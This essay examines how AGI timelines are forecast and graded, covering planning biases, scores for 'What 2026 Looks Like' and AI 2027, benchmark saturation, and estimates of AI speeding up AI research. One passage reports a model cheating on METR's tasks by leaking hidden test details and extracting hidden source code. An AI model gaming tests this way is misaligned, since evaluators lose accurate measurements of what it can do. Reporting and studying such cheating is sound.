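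With about 26 people in each group, the exam-planning study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was nearly 0.8 standard deviations, about twice the effect that Wiese and colleagues found. Studies this small tend to exaggerate the effects they detect. A later experiment also failed to reproduce one of the main claims. Ünlü (2024), in *Goal Distance as Boundary Condition for Backward Planning*, asked 104 people to put 19 tasks in order for a company event one or six months away. Backward planners were more confident of success and felt less short of time, particularly when the event was six months away. But they found their plans no clearer, and they rated the planning harder (4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.4).

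The students in Park and colleagues' studies also became more confident of reaching complex goals when they planned backward. This is compatible with the later finish times predicted in Wiese and colleagues' studies, since someone can feel surer of meeting a deadline while expecting to have less time to spare. A forecaster assessing AGI by 2030 mainly wants to know whether the deadline will be met, and backward planning made students more optimistic about that. The Association for Psychological Science suggests that starting from the goal leads people to assume success. Extra confidence may lead a student to work more and get a better grade, but it only raises a forecaster's estimate.

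### How detail makes a future seem more likely

In 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. Some estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations.

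The average estimate was 0.14% for a suspension alone and 0.47% for an invasion and a suspension. These can't both be right, because a suspension happens in every future where both events happen. Judging two events together to be more likely than one of them alone is called the conjunction fallacy, and Tversky and Kahneman published this example in their 1983 paper on it. They also reported that forecasters gave a 30% fall in American oil consumption a probability of 0.22%, but gave the same fall together with a dramatic rise in oil prices 0.36%.

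Each forecaster saw only one version of a question, so none contradicted themselves. Someone asked only about a suspension may not have thought of Poland, and the longer version supplied a believable cause. The extra detail may therefore have corrected an estimate that was too low or inflated one that was reasonable, and the experiment can't show which. Similarly, a reader who raises their estimate of AGI by 2030 after reading a scenario can't tell whether they learned of a route they had overlooked or were just swayed by a vivid story.

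Tversky and Kahneman found a partial remedy. They asked people what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had a heart attack. 65% gave a higher figure for the second group. When asked instead how many of 100 men fitted each description, only 25% made that mistake. Forecasters can try the same thing by imagining 100 possible futures, counting those in which AGI arrives by 2030, and then counting how many of those also had AI take over the coding at a leading company in 2028.

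Even without extra detail, imagining an event can make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 American presidential election, John Carroll asked people to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. He reported in 1978 that those who had imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than those who had imagined a Ford victory did, though they had learned nothing new about the election.

The effect can reverse when the event is hard to picture. In a 1985 experiment, Steven Sherman and colleagues asked some students to imagine catching an invented disease with vague symptoms that were hard to picture. These students then thought they were less likely to catch it than students who had only read about it. So people may dismiss an AGI date just because they can't picture the world AGI would bring.

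Considering several scenarios can also distort judgement. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock describes asking experts about the possible futures of countries such as Canada, then having them work through detailed scenarios for different outcomes. As each outcome became easier to imagine, the experts raised its probability without lowering the others enough, so the probabilities could add up to more than one. The experts Tetlock calls foxes, who draw on many ideas rather than one big theory, were especially prone to this, although they were generally the better forecasters.

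Suppose a forecaster reads one good scenario for each possible period, then gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2030, a 60% chance of arriving between 2031 and 2045, and a 40% chance of arriving later or never. These add up to 150%, so at least one is too high. Dividing each by 1.5 gives 33%, 40% and 27%, which add up to 100%, but this assumes that the scenarios inflated every probability by the same proportion. The best-written scenario probably inflated the probability of its period more than the others did.

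People still have good reason to write scenarios, though they shouldn't believe one just because it feels convincing. *Conviction Narrative Theory (2022)* argues that people facing radical uncertainty make decisions using narratives, which help them explain the past, simulate possible futures and work out how they feel about those futures. On this view, someone deciding what to do about AGI will rely on a story anyway, and writing it down at least lets others examine it.

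### Ten steps at 80%

If a story has ten steps and each is 80% likely given the earlier ones, the whole story has about an 11% chance of coming true (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107). That chance depends heavily on the number of steps and how likely each one is.

| Chance of each step, given the earlier ones | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 17% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 33% | 11% | 1% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
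| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |

A story as detailed as AI 2027 has far more than 20 steps, so it's almost certain to be wrong somewhere, but it can still get a lot right. If ten steps are each 80% likely and don't depend on each other, there is about a 68% chance that at least eight come true.

The probability of each step depends on whether the earlier ones have happened. Suppose two events each have a 50% chance of happening, but the second has an 80% chance if the first happens. The chance of both is 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%, but someone who ignores the connection would get 25%. Many steps in AI scenarios are connected like this. For example, a company whose AI has already automated its coding is much more likely to automate the rest of its research.

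Ignoring these connections can make almost any outcome look very unlikely. In August 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave Trump a 50% chance at each stage, and so about a 2% chance overall. Trump won. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy, in which a forecaster lists many stages and doesn't raise the later probabilities enough to account for what he would learn from success in the earlier ones. A candidate who has survived five stages is probably stronger than he looked at the start, so 50% is likely to be too low for the sixth.

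### Other paths to the same date

Suppose the ten-step story ends with AGI in 2030. AGI could also arrive by then in ways the story doesn't describe, so the story's 11% probability isn't an argument against that date.

Say that six of the ten steps are technical, such as AI taking over coding, and that the other four are political details, such as the theft of a model, which make no difference to the technical steps. The chance that all six technical steps happen is 0.8⁶, or 26%. The full story accounts for 11 of those 26 percentage points. In the other 15, AGI arrives by the same technical path but the story gets at least one political detail wrong. If there is also a 9% chance that AGI arrives by 2030 through a different technical path, the total looks like this:

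| What happens by the end of 2030 | Probability |
|---|---|
| AGI arrives exactly as the story describes | 11% |
| AGI arrives by the same technical path, with different politics | 15% |
| AGI arrives by another technical path | 9% |
| AGI doesn't arrive | 65% |

The chance of AGI by 2030 is therefore 35%, more than three times the chance that the story comes true. A critic who shows that the model theft is unlikely lowers the chance of the story but not the chance of AGI by 2030. To lower that as well, the critic needs an objection that applies to most of the paths, such as a shortage of electricity.

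This reply answers a bad objection to the date but provides no evidence for the date. The 35% depends on the estimates in the table, and those have to come from somewhere other than the story. The same reasoning applies to the 65%, which covers many futures that perhaps nobody has written up. AI research might run short of money, or long-horizon tasks might turn out to be much harder than the trend suggests. Someone who has read three good scenarios for 2030 and none for 2050 can picture the 2030 futures much more easily.

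### Do these findings apply to AGI?

The arithmetic applies to AGI unchanged, but the experiments on planning direction are much harder to carry over. People are usually too optimistic about their own deadlines, so a technique that leads them to predict later dates tends to make their predictions more accurate. Forecasts of AI progress can err in the other direction. For example, Ajeya Cotra's January 2026 forecast of time horizons was too conservative, and pushing it later would have made it worse.

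A student planning an essay also roughly knows the steps, controls most of them and finishes within weeks, but nobody knows all the steps to AGI. Participants in the planning experiments predicted when they would finish, whereas an AGI backcast starts from an assumed arrival date. The nearest equivalent would be to backcast from 2030, then set that date aside and estimate when AGI is likely to arrive.

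The findings on detail and imagination probably apply better, because Tversky and Kahneman asked professional forecasters, and Tetlock asked political experts, about events they couldn't control. AGI is further from anyone's experience than a diplomatic crisis, so people have less to check a vivid story against. That might make the effect stronger, but nobody has measured this.

No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned people to plan forward from today, backcast from an AGI date or read a detailed scenario, and then compared their forecasts. The closest test on AI timelines is the survey by Grace and colleagues, in which the question format alone changed the dates researchers gave, but it didn't test backcasting or scenarios. Researchers could run the missing experiment without waiting for AGI by asking each group about milestones expected within a year or two and scoring the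 answers.

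## How well have year-by-year timelines held up?

Several people have scored published timelines against events, though never in a controlled experiment. The best-known early timeline is *What 2026 looks like* (2021), which Daniel Kokotajlo wrote at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, almost four years before AI 2027. He wrote a history of 2022, then a history of 2023 that assumed the first had happened, and continued this way to 2026.

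### A future history from 2021

| Year | What the story describes | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Companies turn large models into chatbots that are fun but erratic, and hype builds | OpenAI released ChatGPT that November |
| 2023 | Hype soars and investors fund many new apps, most of which don't work yet | Much as described |
| 2024 | Nobody trains a substantially bigger model, hype fades, the chip shortage starts to ease and AI propaganda spreads | Training runs stayed close to the size he gave, but hype didn't fade and chips stayed scarce |
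| 2025 | AI plays the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as experts do, and developers let models run longer instead of making them bigger | AI reached that level at Diplomacy in 2022, and models that reason at length before answering appeared in 2024 |
| 2026 | AI assistants do useful paid work, hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots, chips run short again, and the internet splits into rival ideological territories | People use chatbots and AI agents widely, but the internet hasn't split in that way |

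Scott Alexander, who helped write AI 2027, lists some of the misses in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. The United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, not in 2024 as the story had it, and the expected rise in AI propaganda did not happen. The propaganda miss affects much of the story, which gives more space to propaganda and censorship than to almost any other subject. The story also has Kamala Harris winning the 2024 election.

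Kokotajlo did better on technical matters. He wrote in 2021 that the largest training run of 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ operations. One of that year's large models, xAI's Grok-2, used about 3 × 10²⁵.

*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) scores 35 predictions selected from the story's first three years on whether each had come true.

| Year of the entry | Right | Partly right or unclear | Wrong | Share fully right |
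|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 78% |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 44% |
| All three | 19 | 9 | 7 | 54% |

(The totals here come from adding up the yearly rows. The post's own totals contain a slip.)

Accuracy fell each year, as one would expect when each entry builds on the one before. The predictions also varied in difficulty. "The hype is building" counts as fully correct for 2022, although it would have been a safe prediction about AI in most recent years. To allow for this, the grader multiplied each prediction's correctness, from 0 to 2, by its difficulty, from 1 to 5. Kokotajlo averaged 3.37 on this measure. In an earlier study that used the same scale, the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov averaged 2.50, but he was predicting 36 years ahead on average, which gives Kokotajlo an advantage in the comparison.

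The grader was an outsider who spent about an hour on the task, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several scores after hearing from Eli Lifland, who was about to publish AI 2027 with Kokotajlo. The score is therefore not entirely independent, but it's still a good result for a story that its author expected to diverge from reality quickly. As a rough comparison, the State of AI Report (2026), an annual industry review, graded 31 of its own 59 one-year predictions (53%) as fully right.

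### AI 2027 at 65% of its predicted pace

Kokotajlo and his co-authors put more numbers into AI 2027, which made it easier to grade. They did so themselves in February 2026, in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). Instead of marking each prediction right or wrong, they asked how fast the world was moving compared with the scenario. The simplest way to calculate this is:

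pace = time a change takes in the scenario ÷ time it takes in reality

OpenAI, for instance, was worth $300 billion when AI 2027 came out in April 2025. In the story, the leading company is worth $500 billion by June, about two months later. OpenAI reached that value in October, after about six months, so its valuation rose at roughly a third of the predicted pace.

| Measure | In AI 2027 | In reality |
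|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue in late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead over the nearest American rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The authors concluded that the measurable predictions were coming true at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and that most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule. In July 2026 they revised the figure to "more like 75%". In August they separately judged overall progress to be at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace.

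These figures depend partly on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 graded predictions concern computing power, which was mostly on schedule. Counting each prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The authors consider computing power less informative than capability, so they averaged within each topic first and then across topics, which gives 58% to 66%. Their reason is sensible, but someone who counted each prediction equally could have reported 84% from the same data.

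Whether progress looks on schedule also depends on which forecast it is compared with. The 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the authors' 2025 model that reaches a superhuman coder in March 2027, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the faulty curve they originally published.

AI 2027 appeared at the start of April 2025, and its takeoff, from automated coding to superintelligence, spans all of 2027. The takeoff therefore runs from 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would run from about 32 to 51 months after publication, or from late 2027 to mid-2029.

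| Pace | Takeoff begins | Superintelligence arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (the scenario) | January 2027 | December 2027 |
| 90% | March 2027 | Spring 2028 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 70% | October 2027 | March 2029 |
| 65% | December 2027 | Mid-2029 |

This conversion assumes that progress will continue at the same fraction of the scenario's pace. The authors didn't fully believe that, because they expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow down. When they included this slowdown in their model, the takeoff at the 65% pace moved to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

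Combining the measures into a single percentage also hides differences between them. The blog Second Thoughts points out that AI's boost to research was only 17% of what AI 2027 had predicted, by its authors' own estimate, while benchmark scores and data-centre construction pulled the average up. Everything in the scenario after early 2027 depends on that boost. A forecaster who averages 17% for the boost with 104% for time horizons gets about 60%, which sounds like a modest delay even though the boost has barely started. One of the authors replied that AI companies' revenue, another sign of how useful the systems are, had since overtaken the scenario.

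*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside check of the scenario's entries for mid-2025, judged that the predictions for August had essentially come true by the end of September, only about a month late. AI 2027 came out in April, so five months of the scenario took six months, or about 83% of the predicted pace. These were the easiest entries to get right, because several of them described products that companies were already building.

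### The entries for 2026

AI 2027 gives its leading company $35 billion in revenue for 2026. The grading post gives $55 billion in annualised revenue, or run rate, by the end of the year. This is usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so for a fast-growing company it is much higher than revenue for the full year. The two figures are compatible, because a company whose run rate grows steadily from $18 billion to $55 billion over twelve months takes in about $33 billion.

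Revenue has almost certainly beaten this forecast. In August 2026 Reuters reported, citing one source, that Anthropic's run rate had passed $65 billion by the end of July. If it stayed there, the last five months of the year would bring in $27 billion, and the first seven would need to bring in only $8 billion. That is likely, since the run rate was already $19–20 billion in the spring, according to *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026), which grades Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essays.

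Valuations are further behind the scenario, which has the leading company worth $2.5 trillion in 2026. Reuters reported in September, citing Bloomberg, that OpenAI was seeking funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

The scenario's figure of $1 trillion for global capital spending on AI is harder to check. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend a total of about $725 billion that year. That total includes some spending that is not on AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, and leaves out every other company and country. The forecast was roughly the right size, but we can't tell from these plans whether it was 20% too high or too low.

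In AI 2027, AI also speeds up algorithmic progress by 50% in early 2026 and by 90% by the end of the year. The best evidence on this comes from METR's stay at Anthropic in the autumn. Drawing on METR's report, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI was speeding up overall progress by 70% by November. One of its calculations assumes 20% for May.

These figures cover all progress, but the scenario's cover only algorithmic progress. If half of ordinary progress comes from algorithms, as AI 2027 assumes, an overall speed-up of 1.2 means algorithms are improving 1.4 times as fast as usual, slightly below the forecast, and a speed-up of 1.7 means they are improving 2.4 times as fast, well above it.

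Lifland and colleagues put the world five months ahead of the scenario on this measure. The scenario's published multipliers suggest a smaller lead, because they rise from 1.9 at the end of 2026 to 3 in January 2027, passing 2.4 within about two months of the November estimate. Either way, if METR is right about a single company, the world was ahead of the scenario by November on the measure where it had been furthest behind in February.

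Time horizons don't show the same lead. In the typical run of the 2025 model, AI can complete tasks that take people about three working weeks, or 120 hours, with 80% success by the end of 2026. METR estimated that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, can complete tasks of about one working week with 50% success. If its 80% horizon is a fifth of that, or eight hours, the 80% horizon would have to double almost four times in under four months to match the model. At the recent pace of one doubling every four months, it would reach 120 hours about a year late.

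So by late 2026 the world was ahead of AI 2027 on revenue, probably ahead on research speed, and well behind on valuations and time horizons. AI may be able to speed up research without being able to finish very long tasks by itself, in which case AI 2027 was wrong about how the two are connected. Or one of the measurements may be misleading. Naam, who compares the scenario with OpenAI's data on real research tasks, thinks even the benchmark horizons are far too high.

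### How the authors' dates moved

Forecasters also used the grading to make new forecasts. The next table gives the year or date by which each forecaster thought a milestone was 50% likely to arrive. The milestones differ, so dates in different rows aren't always comparable.

| When | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | AGI | About 2029 | |
| Before AI 2027 came out | AGI | 2027 | |
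| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | Start of 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

A superhuman AI researcher is roughly an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. In the AI Futures Project's terminology, it comes after the automated coder and before AGI.

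The first large change in the forecasts was toward later dates. In November 2025, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that AGI was not coming in Donald Trump's second term "and never was". Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian report of a story in The Guardian, quotes Kokotajlo as saying that progress seemed somewhat slower than in the scenario.

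Slower progress was only part of the reason. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) also introduced a new model, which assumes that AI speeds up research less before it can do all the coding.

In April 2026 the dates moved earlier again, by about a year and a half for both forecasters. New data explains some of this, including METR's finding that time horizons were doubling faster. But AI Futures Project also cut the time horizon that it thought an automated coder would need from three years of work to one. The effect of that cut is easy to estimate:

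log₂(3 ÷ 1) ≈ 1.6 doublings, or about 6 months at one doubling every 4 months

Assuming a simple exponential trend, the new requirement accounts for about a third of the shift between the two dates. The new requirement may well be an improvement, since the three-year figure was also a guess. But a reader who saw only the two dates would conclude that AI had sped up more than the data showed.

The group had grown unhappy with this requirement anyway. Its August post, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, called the time-horizon method serviceable but said it had huge weaknesses, because nobody knows which horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. The group added methods that extrapolate revenue and how much AI speeds up software engineers. Its dates became slightly earlier, and it felt somewhat more confident in them.

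Lifland and colleagues changed their forecast less than three months later. On 10 November, five days after METR published its report on Anthropic, they predicted that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

This time, new evidence caused most of the change. In August, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, the model had put the chance of so large a speed-up by November at under 4%. If METR's estimate is right, that forecast was far too conservative. The authors suggest several explanations but describe their analysis as highly preliminary.

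They also tried several ways of turning the new estimate into a date. Simple extrapolations of research skill, staff productivity and the share of work that Anthropic has automated gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their main model that matched the November speed-up, the median was February 2027. Requiring the runs to match the smaller speed-up assumed for May as well gave a later date, because it ruled out many runs in which the speed-up was growing fastest. Several of these methods rely on Anthropic's own figures or on METR's report about Anthropic, so their results support one another less than they would if the methods were independent.

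Other forecasters moved in the same direction, though not always as far. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 slightly below 50%. He thinks some people are overreacting, but that many of them should have changed their forecasts months earlier, given what Anthropic and OpenAI had already disclosed. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that a sceptic thought METR's report left out too much, and that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence. The AI Futures Project published nothing further on its timelines in the week after the update, according to a list of its posts up to 18 November.

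Over a year and a half, the authors moved their dates later by two or three years, then earlier by at least as much. Critics can fairly say that forecasts this unstable don't deserve much trust, but a forecaster who never changed dates would have had to ignore a lot of news. The size of the swings is a better guide to the uncertainty than any single date.

### Cautious forecasts missed too

Several of the more cautious forecasters, whose later dates might appeal to someone who distrusts AI 2027, have also made poor forecasts about AI.

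In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which superforecasters and specialists predicted, among other things, how AI would do on three benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. In 2025 the institute published *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened.

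| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Level reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Level reached on MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Level reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the group with the better general record did so by more. In 2026 the institute wrote that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert on its newer standing panel was also substantially underestimating progress. That panel's median year for AGI is 2050, which may still turn out to be right even if its short-run forecasts are too cautious, because benchmark scores can rise quickly while AI remains poor at much of the work people are paid for.

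Cotra's 2020 report erred in the same direction because it underestimated algorithmic progress. Her forecasts of developers' spending and the price of computing were close, according to a retrospective by Scott Alexander quoted in a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*.

The same forecasters can overestimate one measure of AI progress and underestimate another. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* discusses an AI Digest survey in which people predicted AI's results for 2025. According to AI Futures Project, they expected a top score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, and the actual figure was 81%. But they underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two. Moving every forecast date in the same direction would therefore not correct both errors.

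Older predictions of AGI give a longer record. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions, made since 1950, of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third gave a date 15 to 25 years after the prediction. People chose about the same interval in very different decades, even though computers had changed greatly, which suggests that many of them didn't base their dates on the evidence. They may have chosen about two decades because that is soon enough to interest people but far enough away that few will remember the prediction.

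Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts and like predictions that had already failed. AI Impacts later found an error in the comparison between experts and non-experts, which weakens that part of the paper but not its finding about how far ahead the predicted dates fall.

Kokotajlo's forecasts don't follow the old pattern, in which the predicted date stays the same distance away. In 2021 he expected AGI in about eight years. Had he still expected it in eight years in 2026, his date would have moved to 2034, but his medians stayed between 2027 and 2030. He may still be wrong, but we will be able to check his forecast soon. Most of the 95 older predictions gave only a final date, so nobody could check the reasoning until that date had passed, whereas a year-by-year timeline can be checked along the way.

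### How much do early hits prove?

Very few timelines have enough dated detail to grade, and the two best-known have the same lead author. Aschenbrenner's essays could count as a third example. *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* counts three of his eight main predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong (that open-source models would fade), two as open and two as too early to judge. Two or three examples are too few to estimate how reliable a method is.

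The graders usually aren't independent either. AI 2027 was graded by its own writers, who chose which predictions to score and how to average them. They were fairly strict with themselves, since the method they preferred gave a lower figure than the alternative. It would be better for an outsider to set the list of predictions and the scoring rule on the day a timeline is published, before anyone knows the outcomes.

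Selection is also a problem, because many people make predictions about AI and the ones who turn out to be right become famous. If 100 people had each written a three-year story in 2021, each with a 5% chance of scoring well by luck, about five would look far-sighted today, and readers would probably have forgotten the other 95. *2025 in AI predictions* collects some of the ordinary failures, such as a forecast that AI would score 75% by the end of 2025 on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set of questions on which the leading model had scored 37.2%.

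Kokotajlo anticipated part of this objection. In 2021 he challenged future critics of his story to produce one they had written that same year that was equally detailed and more accurate. Few people had written anything comparable, so an accurate story was less likely to appear by luck than in the example of 100 writers. Luck alone is also a less likely explanation because his second attempt began reasonably well too.

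Even if a timeline's early entries all prove correct, we might learn little about when AGI will arrive. Kokotajlo has said that in his draft of the next part of his 2021 story, AI took over the world in 2027. He stopped there because he found the takeover confusing to write, and he published only the years up to 2026. He suspects that many readers who thought AGI was more than 20 years away found the published part about right. They could accept every published entry and still reject the 2027 takeover, because erratic chatbots and excited investors are compatible with AGI arriving in either 2028 or 2060.

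A small calculation with invented numbers shows how little such entries can move a forecast. Suppose someone gives AGI by 2030 a 30% chance. They think the early entries of a timeline have a 60% chance of coming true if AGI is that close, and a 50% chance if it isn't. When the entries come true, the probability of AGI by 2030 becomes:

(0.3 × 0.6) ÷ (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.5) ≈ 34%

Some events distinguish the two possibilities much better. If the same person thinks AI has a 50% chance of substantially speeding up research by late 2026 if AGI is close, but only a 10% chance if it isn't, then confirming the speed-up raises their probability that AGI is close from 30% to 68%. This is why the AI 2027 forecasters updated more on one METR report than on a year of successful predictions about chatbots and revenue. If METR has overestimated AI's contribution, they will have to reverse most of their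 November update.

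## Why can no timeline to AGI be made certain?

An AGI date depends on several uncertainties, and research can reduce some of them far more than others. Better data could settle whether METR has overestimated AI's contribution at Anthropic. It would help much less with the chance of a government ban, the question of whether AGI needs a method nobody has discovered, or the fact that nobody has ever seen AGI arrive.

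### When the tests stop measuring

A forward timeline starts from a measurement, and AI companies have been improving their models faster than testers can write harder tests. In May 2026, METR said its existing tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. A month later, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different values for its time horizon, because Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. On some tasks, Sol slipped code that revealed details of the hidden tests into its intermediate submissions. On another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

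METR normally counts a cheating attempt as a failure. This may be too harsh, because the model might have completed the task without cheating. Counting the attempt as a success is too generous, and discarding it leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The last column of this table extrapolates each value to a working year of 2,000 hours, assuming it doubles every four months.

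| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Reaches 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours | December 2028 |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours | February 2028 |
| Success | Over 270 hours | | By June 2027 |

The choice of scoring rule alone moves the date by a year and a half. The lowest value puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, while the highest would put it far ahead of every model METR had tested. METR considers none of the three values robust. It concluded that Sol wasn't significantly beyond the best existing models, but it based this on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend. That's a sensible way to interpret a bad measurement, but a measurement interpreted using the trend can't also be used to test it.

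Benchmarks with a maximum score can show little further progress once models get close to it. When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level maths problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. Fourteen months later GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to the Chinese technology site QbitAI. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch AI had corrected the benchmark in between and the set had shrunk from 50 problems to 43, but the corrections can't plausibly explain a rise of that size. Better models can now gain at most 2.4 percentage points.

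Benchmark scores can also mislead before they reach their maximum. In one experiment that Sarma and colleagues cite, researchers removed an answer option from questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and GPT-4 correctly guessed the missing option 57% of the time. It may have seen some of the questions in training.

More data does help. The longer tasks that METR introduced in November made it possible to measure a horizon of about a work week for GPT-6 Astra. But longer tasks also take people longer to complete. If METR wanted ten tasks that each take a year, and had three people attempt each one, it would need 30 person-years of work. Even if it hired enough people to do them all at once, it would have to wait a year for the results. If the horizon doubles every four months, it would grow eightfold in that time.

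### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Even with a perfect measurement of today's models, a forecaster wouldn't know how quickly the next ones will improve. That depends partly on how much AI speeds up AI research, and published estimates range from a slowdown to a twelvefold gain.

The slowdown comes from a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025. Experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them 20% faster. METR (2026) later repeated the experiment with newer tools. Developers from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones about 4% less, but both results were compatible with no effect. The true gain may be much larger, because the sample left out some of the developers and tasks that AI helps most. Developers who expected AI to save them a day's work on a task had little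 reason to submit it, since the experiment might require them to do it without AI.

The twelvefold gain comes from informal Slack polls of Anthropic staff in October 2026. Infobae reports that METR treated the answers as very weak evidence because staff gave them little thought and because one person's faster work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

Anthropic also tracks how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. In September it reported that the share had risen from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, though it used its own models to make the ratings. Having Claude lead more of the work doesn't necessarily make research much faster. If Claude did its 26% instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). Any larger speed-up has to come at least partly from AI helping with work that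 people lead. METR's interviews support this, since much of the acceleration came from researchers using AI as an assistant, according to The Indian Express.

Estimates of the company-wide speed-up rose during the autumn. In September, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling of its pace. Its technical document for Claude Opus 5.5, published that month, gave a speed-up of 1.5 times or more, and the one for Haiku 5.5 gave about 1.7. METR estimated 1.9 in November. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* attributes the last increase to the inclusion of unreleased models, which outsiders can't see. Allowing for other doubts, METR thinks the true figure could be between 1.3 and 3.

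Faster progress also doesn't prove that AI is causing the speedup. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared how well several curves predicted data they hadn't been fitted to, and found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of capability. It attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Human researchers could have developed this method without any help from AI.

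### How strong would the feedback have to be?

AI can speed up research without setting off a runaway acceleration, because each advance may also make the next one harder to find. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when progress would keep accelerating even if staff numbers and computing power stopped growing. In the simplest version of their model, this happens when:

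a + b × c > 1

Each letter is an elasticity, the percentage by which one thing changes when another rises by 1%:

- a is the direct effect of existing algorithms on the rate of new improvements.
- b is the effect of better algorithms on AI's capabilities.
- c is the effect of AI's capabilities on the rate of new improvements.

For progress to speed up by itself, the total, a + b × c, has to exceed 1, because the rate of improvement must grow faster than the stock of improvements already made. Economists have found that a is well below 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors, so AI's own contribution, b × c, has to make up the difference. With invented values of 0.5 for a, 0.6 for b and 0.7 for c, the total is 0.92 and progress gradually slows. Raising only c to 0.9 brings the total to 1.04, and progress speeds up by itself. METR (2026), a note on the paper by two of its authors, describes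 c as the most uncertain relationship in the model.

Using real data, Cunningham and colleagues also roughly estimate that for AI progress to accelerate in a self-sustaining way, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Based on how much engineers say AI helps them, the figure has been around 9% since coding agents appeared. The feedback therefore isn't strong enough yet, but they think it is getting stronger and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

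In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam estimates that the feedback would have to be five to ten times as strong just to sustain itself, whereas Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply about 1.7 times. Naam adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

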